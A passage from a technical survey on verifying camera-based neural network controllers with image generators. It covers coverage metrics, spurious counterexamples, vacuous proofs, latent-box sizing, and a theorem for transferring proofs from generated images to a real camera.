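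The aircraft's own shadow, which contributed to TaxiNet's failures, is particularly hard to include in a 3D scene model. It moves with the camera, so a fixed model of the runway can't contain it. Someone would have to add the aircraft and the sun to the scene and calculate the shadow for each pose. A learned generator could learn to reproduce the shadow from its training images.

A scene model also covers only the place it represents. A splat scene of one airport gives no information about another, whereas Ma and colleagues trained their lane-keeping generator on images from several simulated towns. This limit matters less for a machine like the warehouse robot, which always works in the same building under lights that the operator controls. A scene model seems the better choice there, provided someone updates it when the shelves move.

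## How can one measure whether a generator covers real camera images?

Learned generators and scene models both leave out some of what a camera records. To find out how much, one can collect camera images in known states and check how closely the generator can reproduce each one. The result depends on which images one tests, how thoroughly one searches the latent box, and what counts as close.

### Distance to the nearest generated image

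For a real image x taken in state s, the basic measure is the distance to the nearest image that the generator g can produce in the same state:

d(x, s) = min ‖g(s, z) − x‖, over all z in the latent box

*Coverage* within a distance r is the share of real images for which d(x, s) is at most r.

The search for a matching generated image has to use the same state as the camera image, because the proof does. Suppose a generator draws the view from 3 m left of the centreline whenever its input is 1 m. A camera image taken at 3 m has a perfect match among the generated images, but the proof doesn't include that match for an aircraft at 3 m. Measured states are never exact, so it seems reasonable to include states within the measurement error in the search. The search must also stay inside the latent box, since the proof doesn't cover images outside it.

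*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) introduced separate measures of realism and coverage, because a single score can't show how a generator fails. *Precision* is the share of generated images that are realistic. *Recall* is the share of real images that the generator can produce, so it measures coverage. Both differ from average fidelity, which compares each real image with whatever the generator outputs for that state.

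The patch of road that has grey level 150 in sunlight and 100 in shade shows the difference. Half the real images show each level, and only exact matches count:

| Generator's output | RMSE | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 125 | 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Always 150 | 35 | 100% | 50% |
| 100 or 150 at random | 35 | 100% | 100% |
| Any level from 0 to 255 at random | 78 | Near 0% | 100% |

The generator that always outputs 150 has the same RMSE and precision as the one that outputs both levels, but it never shows shade. A proof that uses it would succeed without checking how the controller behaves in shade. The generator that outputs any level makes a proof harder, because the proof has to cover many unreal images, but a successful proof would cover both real ones. Low recall is therefore a more serious fault than low precision in a generator used for verification. Akinwande and colleagues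 mostly fixed the latent values at the middle of the box, so their RMSE scores don't show whether recall is low.

### Why exact matches almost never occur

For real images, which are more complicated than a single grey level, exact recall is practically always zero. In any one state, the taxiing generator has only two latent variables, so its images form a surface in a 128-dimensional pixel space. This surface has no volume, just as a line drawn on paper has no area.

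To see why, divide the range of each latent variable into n equal intervals, which gives n² small squares. Suppose the generator is smooth enough that no pixel changes by more than L/n within a square, for some fixed L. The images from one square then fit into a 128-dimensional cube with sides of length L/n. Together, the cubes have a volume of at most

n² × (L/n)¹²⁸ = L¹²⁸ / n¹²⁶

Since n can be as large as one likes, the volume must be zero.

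*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that a generator's images occupy zero volume in the space of all possible images if the generator has fewer inputs than pixels and is built from weighted sums and the usual functions, such as ReLUs and sigmoids. *On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) gives a similar proof for any generator whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Camera noise affects every pixel separately, so it spreads real images through all 128 dimensions, and the probability that a real image exactly matches one the generator can produce is zero.

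Removing the noise would not help much. Arjovsky and Bottou also show that two thin sets shifted slightly at random overlap in at most a negligible part of each, much as two curves on paper normally cross only at isolated points. In one experiment, they trained a GAN, froze its generator and trained a new discriminator. The discriminator soon separated real from generated images almost perfectly, even when the generated images looked very good. This shows that the two sets differ, but it doesn't measure how much.

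Coverage therefore needs a tolerance r above zero, and the camera's noise sets a minimum for it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, noise alone puts a typical image about 0.01 × √126 ≈ 0.11 from the surface. For a 64 by 64 image, the distance is about 0.64.

### Finding the nearest image with a verifier

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz and colleagues measured these distances for the taxiing generator. For each of the 10,000 training images, they fixed the state and used a verifier to find the latent values that give the nearest generated image.

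Finding the closest generated image is the same kind of optimisation problem as finding the smallest steering angle in a cell, so branch and bound can solve it. The search bounds the distance over every piece of the latent box, so it can't miss a much better match elsewhere. The computation is feasible here because there are only two latent variables.

The result is one distance per image. Plotting the share of images below each distance gives the coverage for every r, so there is no need to choose r in advance.

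A distance of 1 could mean that a single pixel is white instead of black, or that all 128 pixels are off by about 23 grey levels. Even a distance of 0.32 may be harmful, since it equals a change of 0.028 in every pixel, the level at which Julian and colleagues' worst-case noise became dangerous.

The metric helped compare the distilled generator with the small network trained directly against the GAN's discriminator. The directly trained network suffered from *mode collapse*, meaning it produced only a few kinds of image that fooled the discriminator. It seemed to generate only views from between the painted dashes of the centreline.

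Katz and colleagues found that distances for the distilled generator were smaller and less spread out. Its worst match, near the edge of the state space, showed the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The worst match for the collapsed network lacked large sections of a centreline dash. Precision alone might have missed this fault, because a picture taken between two dashes is realistic.

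They also used the metric to check their latent box. In their first verification results, latent values near the edge of the original range of −1 to 1 often produced images with visible flaws. They cut the range to −0.8 to 0.8, which removed 36% of the latent area, and found no significant loss of recall. This is a sensible way to justify a narrower box because it shows that few of the tested images depended on the removed part.

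The main weakness of this test is that it used the same 10,000 images that trained the larger GAN, so the distilled generator may reproduce them better than new ones. The images also all came from one 200-metre stretch of a single simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather conditions and times of day for future work. Short distances in this test are therefore weak evidence that the generator covers images from other conditions or other parts of the runway.

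### Gradient search and average errors

Ma and colleagues used separate test images, which removes the first of these problems. They also state precisely what their safety guarantee requires:

sup inf ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε

Here h is the real camera, and ω stands for everything in the environment that affects the image. The infimum (inf) over the latent values z gives the distance from a real image to its nearest generated image. The supremum (sup) over all states and environments gives the largest such distance. A single real image farther than ε from its nearest generated image would break the assumption.

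To test it, they trained generators with 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 16, 32 and 64 latent variables. For each test image, they adjusted the latent values by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the values in the direction that most quickly reduces the error between the generated image and the test image. The average squared error fell rapidly as they added latent variables, in all four settings.

Gradient descent can stop at latent values that no small step improves, even if a much better match exists elsewhere. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results pessimistic. This is the safer kind of error for measuring coverage. If the search finds a latent value inside the box whose image is within r of the real image, the real image is covered, even if a closer match exists. A verifier is needed only to show that an image is not covered.

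Averaging is a bigger problem because it errs in the other direction. Suppose 990 of 1,000 test images have a squared error of 0.001 and ten have an error of 0.1. The average is about 0.002, but the error on the worst images is 50 times that. If those ten were the only images with low sun, the average would hide the one condition that the generator can't reproduce. Reporting the largest distance as well would bring the test closer to the assumption, though no finite test can establish a supremum over all environments.

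The error per pixel also does not account for image size. A mean squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a distance of 0.36 for the 8 by 16 images and 2.02 for the drone's 64 by 64 images. The assumption concerns this total distance, so the same average error implies a much larger ε for the drone.

More latent variables make coverage easier to achieve but verification harder. A generator with 128 latent variables could copy each one to a pixel and achieve perfect coverage, but the proof would then have to account for every possible image, which the generator was supposed to avoid. Even 64 would be far harder to verify than the ten in Ma and colleagues' main generators.

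### The necessary subset and sufficient likelihood properties

Wong and Kolter had already defined two ways a learned set of images can match real data. Let S(x) be the set of altered versions that their generator can produce from an image x, and let x̃ be a real altered version of x.

- *Necessary subset*: S(x) has this property with error δ if it contains an image closer than δ to x̃.
- *Sufficient likelihood*: S(x) has this property at level δ if the model, averaged over random latent values, assigns x̃ a likelihood of at least δ.

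The necessary subset property is coverage for a single image, with the unaltered image in place of the state. Sufficient likelihood also requires that random latent values produce something like the real image reasonably often. A proof doesn't need sufficient likelihood, since it covers every point of the latent box, however unlikely. But if only one latent point in a million produces a dark shadow, random simulation will almost never test the controller on it, even if the necessary subset property holds.

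Wong and Kolter prove that training a conditional variational autoencoder well enough gives both properties. To prove the necessary subset property, they use the distribution of latent values that the encoder outputs for each image. The first term of the training objective bounds the decoder's average squared error over that distribution. If the average is at most A, any region holding a share 1 − α of the probability must contain a point with an error of at most A/(1 − α), because otherwise the average would be higher than A. For example, if A = 0.02 and the region holds half the probability, some point in it has an error of at most 0.04. The second term limits how far this region can lie from the centre of the latent space, so the point is inside a ball of known size.

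The theorem applies only to images for which the objective has reached the required values, so it gives no assurance about a new kind of image until someone evaluates the objective for it. The corresponding bound on the average error over random latent values is much weaker, because it includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the second term.

They measured both kinds of error on test images:

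| Altered images | Error of a close match | Average error with random latent values |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotated, resized and moved | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Photographs with fog, blur and similar changes | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Scenes under 25 lighting conditions | 0.006 | 0.049 |

Random latent values give errors five to eight times as large. This is expected even with a good generator, because one that can produce many kinds of weather should rarely produce the right one by chance. Judging coverage from random samples would therefore be misleading.

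The search method also affects the measured error. For the digits, the encoder's first guess had an error of 0.29, and 50 steps of gradient search reduced it to 0.11 with the same generator. For the photographs, the search slightly increased the error, from 0.005 to 0.006. Like Ma and colleagues' results, these figures are all averages.

Wong and Kolter also used data to choose the size of their latent set. They took the smallest ball containing the encoder's central estimate for every validation image, which gave a radius of 28 for the altered photographs. They found that cutting the radius to 5 would keep all the examples of motion blur but leave out frost, fog and snow. An engineer who shrinks a latent box to make a proof succeed could therefore remove whole types of weather without noticing. Such a test would be particularly useful for Cai and colleagues' braking benchmark, because its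 latent box is very narrow.

### Estimating recall from samples

Searching for the nearest image is slow for large generators, so researchers in image generation usually estimate recall from random samples. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) use an image classifier to convert 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images into lists of features. They draw a sphere around each generated image in feature space, just large enough to reach its third-nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere. Swapping the real and generated sets gives precision.

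Measuring precision and recall separately reveals faults that a single score can miss. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared two versions of a face generator that had almost the same FID score, although nearly all the faces from one version were visibly broken. In another test, a generator had a good FID score for pictures of lemons and broccoli but very low recall, so it missed much of their variety.

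The method doesn't transfer well to a controller. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose features that probably put less weight on the exact position of things in the picture, because a sample rarely contains a near-exact match. But a taxiing aircraft's controller has to read the position of the line, and a generated image with the line in the wrong place could count as a good match. The standard method also pools all the images, so it would have to be repeated for each small range of states.

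Park and Kim (2023), in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, point out that the spheres are sensitive to outliers. Suppose a generator produces images with grey levels 100, 101, 102 and 103, plus a stray image at 180. The stray image's third-nearest neighbour is at 101, so its sphere has a radius of 79 and covers everything from 101 upwards. A real image at 150 then counts as covered, although the nearest generated image is 30 levels away. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (2023) also shows that in high dimensions, two generators whose images are equally far from the real ones can get very different scores.

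In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of such metrics on simple artificial data where the right answer was known. All six recall-type metrics failed a basic test of mode collapse, and all six missed a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, though they accept that an imperfect metric can still be useful. Verification needs an absolute answer, because even the best available generator may omit shadows.

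Katz and colleagues' search uses no spheres, so a stray image can't inflate its coverage. But it does use Euclidean distance, which can be smaller for an important difference in a few pixels than for trivial differences in many. If two pixels of a centreline dash are too dark by 0.3 each, the distance is 0.42. If every pixel is wrong by 0.04, some too bright and some too dark, the distance is 0.45. The image with the darkened dash scores better, although it is probably worse for steering.

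### How many real images would be enough?

Statistical guarantees about generated images are easy to obtain because a generator can supply unlimited samples. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) uses generated images to estimate how much pixel noise a classifier tolerates on average. By its formula, about 32,000 images are enough to estimate this score to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. But the guarantee holds only for the generator's own distribution. If the generator never produces shadows, taking more samples won't test the classifier on them.

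Bounding a generator's coverage requires real images. Suppose an engineer collects 10,000 fresh images, independently and under the conditions in which the controller will operate, and finds a generated image within r of every one. The direct calculation for sampled starting states applies here too. If a share p of all such images has no generated image within r, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.03%. So with 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of such images are uncovered.

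That sounds small, but a camera takes many images. At 20 frames a second, 0.03% could be one uncovered frame every 167 seconds.

| Real images, all covered | Share that may be uncovered | At 20 frames a second, one every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 17 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 167 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 4.6 hours |

To lower the figure to one frame in 1,000 hours, an engineer would need about 216 million images, each with a measured state and a successful search. The bound is weaker if some images are uncovered. If 10 of 10,000 images were uncovered, the true share could be as high as about 0.17%.

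The engineer can set r to the largest distance in the sample, rather than choosing it beforehand, and get the same bound. This value is too small only if none of the sampled images came from the 0.03% with the largest distances. However, the images must not have influenced the training of the generator or the choice of latent box.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. At 20 frames a second, 10,000 consecutive frames take just over eight minutes to record, probably in a single kind of weather. Even with frames from 20 drives, the sample is closer to 20 observations than to 10,000 if all the frames from a drive tend to be covered or uncovered together. Twenty observations, all covered, only rule out an uncovered share above about 14%.

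Failures also cluster during operation, but the bound is the same whether they are clustered or isolated. An uncovered share of 0.03% could mean one isolated frame every 167 seconds, which the controller might easily correct for after the next image, or 200 uncovered frames in a row, ten seconds of driving, about once every nine hours.

In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate, provided each gap in detection was short enough. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for automated driving, describes how repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle can produce a wrong estimate of its speed and lead to a dangerous left turn. It therefore defines hazards by sequences of errors and requires a separate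 step to link the probability of a sequence to the probability of errors in single frames. A coverage test could similarly treat each drive as one observation and record its longest run of uncovered frames.

Failures can also be concentrated in a few states without much effect on the overall share. The taxiing grid has 16,384 cells, so 10,000 images provide less than one per cell. If the generator covered no real images in four cells, only about 0.024% of evenly spread images would be uncovered, which is within the bound. A proof that involves one of those cells would then rely on images that the camera never takes there.

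## When is a counterexample or a proof over generated images worthless?

If the generator misses some images the camera could take, a proof is less informative, but a counterexample loses little value. Unrealistic images have the opposite effect. The table compares two idealised generators. One produces every image the camera could take in each state, plus some it could not. The other produces only images the camera could take, but not all of them.

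| | Range too wide | Range too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Proof succeeds | It covers every real image, so the unreal ones do no harm | It leaves out real images and may be vacuous |
| Counterexample found | It may depend on an image that no camera takes | It uses images the camera could take, so it is probably genuine |

A *spurious counterexample* is a reported failure that cannot happen in the real system. A *vacuous guarantee* is a correct proof that reveals little about the real system because the images it covers are too few or too irrelevant.

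A generator can produce images the real camera would never capture and also miss images it would. Suppose a generator of camera images for a taxiing aircraft sometimes draws a bent centreline and never draws a shadow. The proof fails because of the bent line, so an engineer shrinks the latent box until the line is always straight and the proof succeeds. This removes the spurious counterexample, but the proof still doesn't cover images with shadows.

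### Noise as a counterexample

The simplest demonstrations of spurious counterexamples come from image classifiers. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) lets a requirement refer to other networks, called *specification networks*. For example, a requirement could be that a car must brake whenever a separately trained network detects a stop sign, so nobody has to define a stop sign in pixels.

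A specification network can also restrict a proof to familiar images. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder g, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, usually more accurately if the image resembles its training data. For a classifier f and a digit c, they required that

if no pixel of g(x) differs from x by more than ε, and f labels x as c, then f's confidence exceeds δ

In a comparison on handwritten digits of 14 by 14 pixels, checking the same requirement without the autoencoder often produced counterexamples that were random noise, and none of those examined looked close to a real digit. The two published counterexamples found with the autoencoder are much easier to interpret. These are a few selected pictures, so they don't show how often the autoencoder helps.

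*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses a *flow model*, a generator that also runs backwards, so every image has exactly one latent point. Its 10-by-10-pixel images therefore need 100 latent variables. The model's layers stretch every part of the space by the same factor, so the probability density of an image is a fixed multiple of the density at its latent point. All images above a given density then come from a ball around the centre of the latent space. An engineer can choose how much probability the ball holds and verify only the images that come from it.

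With a ball holding 1% of the probability, the verifier found recognisable sevens and eights that the classifier labelled with too little confidence. Without the flow model, it found noise. However, changing only the confidence threshold sometimes produced digits from the same ball that were far less typical. The ball leaves out 99% of the digits the model generates, so it would be a weak basis for a proof.

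### How often are generated failures genuine?

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured how often test generators produce invalid images. They ran five tools that search for images a classifier gets wrong. Each tool produced 100 images from handwritten fives and 100 from fives on house numbers, and four of the tools also produced 20 from photographs of pizza. The researchers recruited 220 people online and had two of them judge each image. An image counted as valid if they could recognise something in it that belonged to the task. Images on which the two disagreed were discarded.

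The results for Sinvad and Feature Perturbations are the most relevant here because both tools search inside a generative model. The last column is the product of the two before it and estimates the share of reported failures that were genuine.

| Images | Tool | Valid | Label unchanged, if valid | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| Handwritten digits | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 53% |
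| House numbers | Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| House numbers | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| Photographs | Sinvad | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| Photographs | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for photographs are very uncertain because the two judges agreed on only ten of Sinvad's images. Most of Sinvad's house-number images looked real, but the original 5 had usually turned into another digit, so the classifier had often made no mistake.

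In a control loop, the state plays the role of the label. If a generator receives a position 3 m left of the centreline but draws a realistic view from 1 m right of the centreline, the controller will steer the wrong way for the stated position. The resulting counterexample is spurious, and checking only whether images look real would miss the error.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) found that 42% of generated tests were invalid on average. It covered three tools that change pixels directly and eight classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers. One tool, DeepConcolic, produced no valid tests. But an automated filter judged validity, not people. Riccio and Tonella later applied the same filter to digits from DLFuzz, another of the three tools. The filter accepted 37% of them, while people accepted every one on which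 they agreed. So 42% is probably too high if "invalid" means unrecognisable.

Recognisability is a weak test, though, because people can easily read a five on a patchy grey background even if the camera in question would never record such an image. Neither study tested whether a particular camera could have taken the image in a particular state, so neither gives a rate of spurious counterexamples for controllers.

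### Loose bounds or bad images?

A proof can fail because the verifier computed bounds that are too wide, even when none of the images is bad. To check, an engineer can run the surrogate system from states in the unresolved cell. If a run ends in a collision, the engineer can inspect the sequence of images from that run. If no run fails, loose bounds are the more likely cause, although the runs may have missed a rare failure.

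The braking benchmark shows how much loose bounds can matter. Akinwande and colleagues used the same generator as Cai and colleagues and proved safe all but one of the 3,868 greyscale cells that the earlier work had left unresolved at 20 Hz. Bad images can hardly have caused the original failures, because a better analysis succeeded with the same images.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* also distinguishes between *mixed* and *loose* cells. A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states, so no bound can prove the whole cell safe or unsafe. A loose cell contains only one kind, but its bounds are too wide to prove which. The method runs 1,000 simulations and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the robustness score at other starting states. If the predicted score changes sign within a cell, the method treats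 the cell as mixed and splits it across the predicted boundary. Otherwise, it uses action-guided splitting.

These simulations also use generated images, so they can show that part of a cell is unsafe in the surrogate system, but not whether an unrealistic image is the reason. Geng and colleagues' pixel bounds can't show this either, because they combine the actual variation in the generator's output with the verifier's over-approximation. Sampling images from the latent box would show how much of the bounds' width comes from images the generator produces.

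### Flaws at the edge of the latent range

Katz and colleagues cut their latent range from ±1 to ±0.8 because verification turned up flawed images. A verifier is good at finding such images because it searches each cell for the most extreme steering angle, which a flawed image can easily cause.

Generators are probably less reliable near the edge of their training range because they have training examples on only one side of it. In the action-guided study, Geng and colleagues give the GAN's training range for the braking task as −0.05 to 0.05, but they illustrate its pixel bounds over −0.08 to 0.08. Some of the width of those bounds may come from latent values that the generator never received during training.

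### Images between two kinds of scene

A continuous generator must also produce images between separate groups of real ones. If one latent variable determines whether the vehicle ahead is a white van or a red car, some of its values might give a pink vehicle with half a roof.

Training can make the transition very abrupt. If it takes up a millionth of the latent range, 5,000 random images have about a 0.5% chance of including one from the transition. The verifier still has to cover the transition, and the steep change there can make its bounds looser. A generator can therefore look excellent in random samples and still produce spurious counterexamples.

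Separate generators would avoid some of these transitions. Abu Zaid and colleagues trained one flow model per digit, so no latent path has to turn a seven into an eight. But a single model of sevens still has to connect sevens with a crossbar to sevens without one. For the vehicle ahead, one could train one generator for vans and another for cars, then require the controller to be safe with both. This requires knowing in advance which kinds of scene to separate.

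### Light that changes at every step

In the taxiing and braking proofs, the latent values can change completely from one image to the next. The braking analysis has four latent variables at each of its 238 steps, so it allows 952 independent values, whereas four would be enough if the conditions stayed the same.

Whether this matters depends on the controller. Suppose a car overcorrects, so that each second it crosses to the other side of the lane centre and ends up half as far away. An error caused by the light adds or subtracts 0.5 m. If x is the position, then

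x′ = −0.5x ± 0.5

In steady light the sign never changes. If the latent variables can change every second, the verifier can choose the worst sign each time. Starting from the lane centre, the positions are:

| Time | Steady light | Light that changes every second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| 2 s | 0.25 m | −0.75 m |
| 3 s | 0.38 m | 0.88 m |
| 4 s | 0.31 m | −0.94 m |

If the lane allows 0.8 m on either side, the car stays in the lane under steady light but leaves it after three seconds of flickering light. That sequence of images is unrealistic, even if each image is realistic on its own. With a gentler controller that follows x′ = 0.5x ± 0.5, the worst case is steady light, which moves the car towards 1 m and out of the lane, so the counterexample would be genuine.

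Holding every latent variable constant would be a mistake. In the taxiing generator, the two latent variables mainly represent the aircraft's position along the runway, which should change as the aircraft moves and determines how much of a centreline dash is visible. A proof with fixed latent values would leave out the normal sequence of dashes and gaps, so it could be easier to complete but less relevant. Sunlight should stay nearly constant over a few seconds, while position should advance at the taxi speed. Either rule is hard to impose when the latent variables are unnamed, because a single variable may affect both sunlight and position.

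### Proofs that cover too little

Mode collapse can make a guarantee vacuous. A proof using Katz and colleagues' collapsed taxiing network would apparently cover only a runway without centreline dashes. The proof might well be easier to complete, because there would be less variation to bound.

The traffic-sign results of Xie and colleagues may have a related weakness. For each of ten signs, they trained a detector and required a classifier to name the sign whenever the detector reported it. They repeated this with five sets of networks. The verification covered every possible 16-by-16-pixel image, including noise, and still proved all 50 cases. On handwritten digits, the same requirement failed in every case where verification finished.

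Xie and colleagues suggest that the proofs succeeded because of the low resolution. They may also have succeeded because some of the detectors, which had only three hidden layers of five neurons, never reported a sign. The requirement would then hold whatever the classifier did. Running each detector on real pictures of its sign would show whether this happened, but the study reports no such check.

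A proof can also have little relevance if the generator produces only one image per state. But a poor-looking image does not by itself make a proof vacuous. In the action-guided study, Geng and colleagues increased the weight on matching the controller's commands from 0.1 to 100. For MountainCar, the squared image error rose about fivefold, while the average command error fell from 0.020 to 0.013. For a proof about motion, the commands matter more than the appearance of the images. The study measured both errors against one true image per state, so the results don't cover other lighting.

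### How much does a latent box hold?

A narrow latent box can have nearly the same effect as a generator that produces only one image per state. Judging how narrow a box is requires comparing it with the distribution of latent values used in training.

In the taxiing study, both latent variables were uniform, so the narrower box still holds 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the latent distribution.

The braking benchmark limits each of four latent variables to between −0.01 and 0.01. The appendix of Cai and colleagues lists the latent input as standard normal for both generators, the convolutional one for greyscale images and the transformer one for colour. The density of a standard normal variable near zero is about 0.399, so the probability that one variable falls in the range is 0.02 × 0.399 ≈ 0.008. For all four, it is

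0.00798⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹

If the appendix describes the training correctly, the box contains about four billionths of the distribution's probability. Someone who generated 20 images a second from random latent values would wait about 143 days, on average, for one from inside the box.

This low probability does not necessarily mean little visual variety. Adding six latent variables that the generator ignores, restricted to the same limits, would reduce the probability to about 10⁻²¹ without removing any images. Similarly, if the flow model's 100 latent variables follow a Laplace distribution, a ball that holds 1% of the probability still has about 78% of the radius of one that holds half. The smaller ball could therefore contain much of the variety in the generated digits.

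The box should be judged by how much the image changes across it. Suppose the road brightens in proportion to a latent variable, by 40 grey levels per standard deviation. A change of 0.01 standard deviations then brightens it by 0.4 of a level, which a camera with 256 levels would barely register. But if the generator switched abruptly between two scenes at zero, even a tiny box around zero would contain both.

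Cai and colleagues do not report how much their images vary across the box. One could check by comparing a few thousand images from the box, and the perception network's distance estimates for them, with a few thousand from the whole distribution. If the estimates hardly vary inside the box but vary widely across the whole distribution, the proofs cover almost none of the variation that the generator learned.

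Until someone makes this comparison, it seems reasonable to treat the greyscale proofs as covering little more than one image per distance. That image may also be poor, since Akinwande and colleagues measured low structural similarity. Resolving all 10,000 cells was an advance in verification, but it is weak evidence about braking in varied conditions. Cai and colleagues say that covering wider latent ranges is a goal that will require more scalable methods.

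Small latent bounds do not always exclude images the GAN can generate. The GAN that Geng and colleagues used for their own braking task had latent variables between −0.05 and 0.05, but they describe this as its full training range. If so, the box covers the GAN's whole distribution.

### Likelihood thresholds and validity filters

Likelihood thresholds such as VeriFlow's exclude images to which a model assigns low likelihood. Their main weakness is that these likelihoods can be misleading. Dola and colleagues warn that a generative model trained on one collection can assign higher densities to images from another. For example, a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, can assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A strict threshold also excludes rare but real conditions, such as low sun,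 which may be the conditions that cause accidents.

Validity filters have the same difficulty. Dola and colleagues set their filter's threshold by comparing digits with pictures of clothing, which is an easy test because clothing looks nothing like digits. The filter wrongly rejected only 0.3% of real digits and accepted 1.42% of the clothing. It did much worse on the altered digits that Riccio and Tonella collected. Among images on whose validity people agreed, it rejected 138 judged valid and accepted all 19 judged invalid. A second filter, SelfOracle, also accepted all 19.

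Riccio and Tonella report that the filters matched human judgement 78% of the time overall. Most of the images were valid, so even a filter that accepted everything would have matched human judgement most of the time. On photographs, both filters did accept everything, including the Sinvad images that people rejected.

The effect of a filter's errors depends on where the engineer applies it. If the filter only sorts counterexamples after the search, a wrong rejection may hide a genuine failure, but the cell still doesn't count as verified. If the filter is part of the requirement, as in the work of Xie and colleagues, the proof doesn't cover any image the filter wrongly rejects, so a filter meant to prevent spurious counterexamples can make the guarantee vacuous. It seems safer to use filters only for sorting, unless someone has measured how many real camera images they reject.

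### Replay and human review

Replaying a counterexample in the original simulator tests it more directly. Akinwande and colleagues' higher-precision reruns use the same generator, so they rule out rounding errors but not bad images. For their colour model, one could set the same distance, speed and sun height in CARLA and let the controller drive on CARLA's images. The sun should stay at one height throughout each replay, because CARLA could also reproduce a physically impossible sequence of sun heights.

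A collision in the replay would show that the failure does not depend on the generator's mistakes. A replay without a collision is harder to interpret, especially with unnamed latent variables, because nobody knows which weather or scenery they represent. The engineer would have to try many conditions and might still miss the right one.

A counterexample doesn't need a replay if it starts where no controller could stop in time, because the collision would happen with any images. About 3,300 of the 3,464 greyscale braking cells with a collision contain such a start, so the quality of the generator matters only for the remaining 160 or so.

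People can easily reject an image of a vehicle with half a roof, but they judge small errors poorly. On house numbers, the two judges in Riccio and Tonella's study agreed on only 68% to 76% of the images, depending on the tool. It would be much harder to tell from an 8 by 16 pixel image whether an aircraft is 3 m or 3.5 m from the centreline. Human review seems most useful for finding gross flaws in a few counterexamples before engineers spend time on them.

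None of these remedies can reveal an image that the generator never produces. Finding such gaps requires real images and a coverage test, but running the verifier on a deliberately bad controller takes little effort and can warn of a gap. Suppose engineers know that an older controller fails when the aircraft's shadow crosses the centreline, as TaxiNet did. If the verifier proves that controller safe in the states where it is known to fail, the generator or its latent box must be leaving out the shadow, and a proof for the new controller would not cover it either.

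## Does a proof over generated images hold for the real camera?

A proof that uses an image generator applies to the surrogate system. To extend it to the actual vehicle, an engineer has to bound the difference between the generated images and the camera's, then make the proof cover that difference. Ma and colleagues show how this can work with a theorem that has a short proof but relies on an assumption that is hard to satisfy.

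### The transfer theorem

Let h(s, ω) be the image the real camera takes in state s and environment ω, and let g(s, z) be the image generated for state s and latent input z. The premise is that for every state and every environment, some z in the latent box satisfies ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε. Ma and colleagues call this premise much weaker than assuming that g approximates h, because the generator may also produce images that no camera takes.

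Now define two sequences of sets that begin with the same starting state, S₀ = Ŝ₀ = {s₀}:

- with the camera: S_{t+1} = { f(s, C(o)) : s in S_t, o = h(s, ω) for some ω }
- with the generator and a margin: Ŝ_{t+1} = { f(s, C(o)) : s in Ŝ_t, ‖o − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε for some z }

Nobody can compute S_t, because h has no formula, but a verifier can over-approximate Ŝ_t. By the theorem, S_t lies inside Ŝ_t at every step, so if no Ŝ_t contains an unsafe state, the vehicle with its real camera avoids all unsafe states too.

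The proof is by induction. The two sets are equal at the start. Suppose S_t lies inside Ŝ_t, and take any state s in S_t and any image o that the camera could record there. Then s is also in Ŝ_t, and by the premise, o is within ε of some generated image for s. The next state, f(s, C(o)), therefore belongs to Ŝ_{t+1}. This holds for every such s and o, so S_{t+1} lies inside Ŝ_{t+1}.

The theorem can even make up for variation that the generator lacks. The patch of road in the earlier example has grey level 150 in sunlight and 100 in shade. A decoder that always outputs 125 satisfies the premise with ε = 25, and the proof must then cover every level from 100 to 150, including the two real ones.

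The premise also doesn't involve the controller, so retraining it leaves ε unchanged. The theorem takes the dynamics f as known. If a wet runway makes the aircraft turn less than f predicts, the aircraft can leave the computed set even when every image has a perfect match.

### Can anyone confirm the premise?

The premise is about the worst image in any environment, so neither a finite sample nor the average errors that Ma and colleagues measured can establish it.

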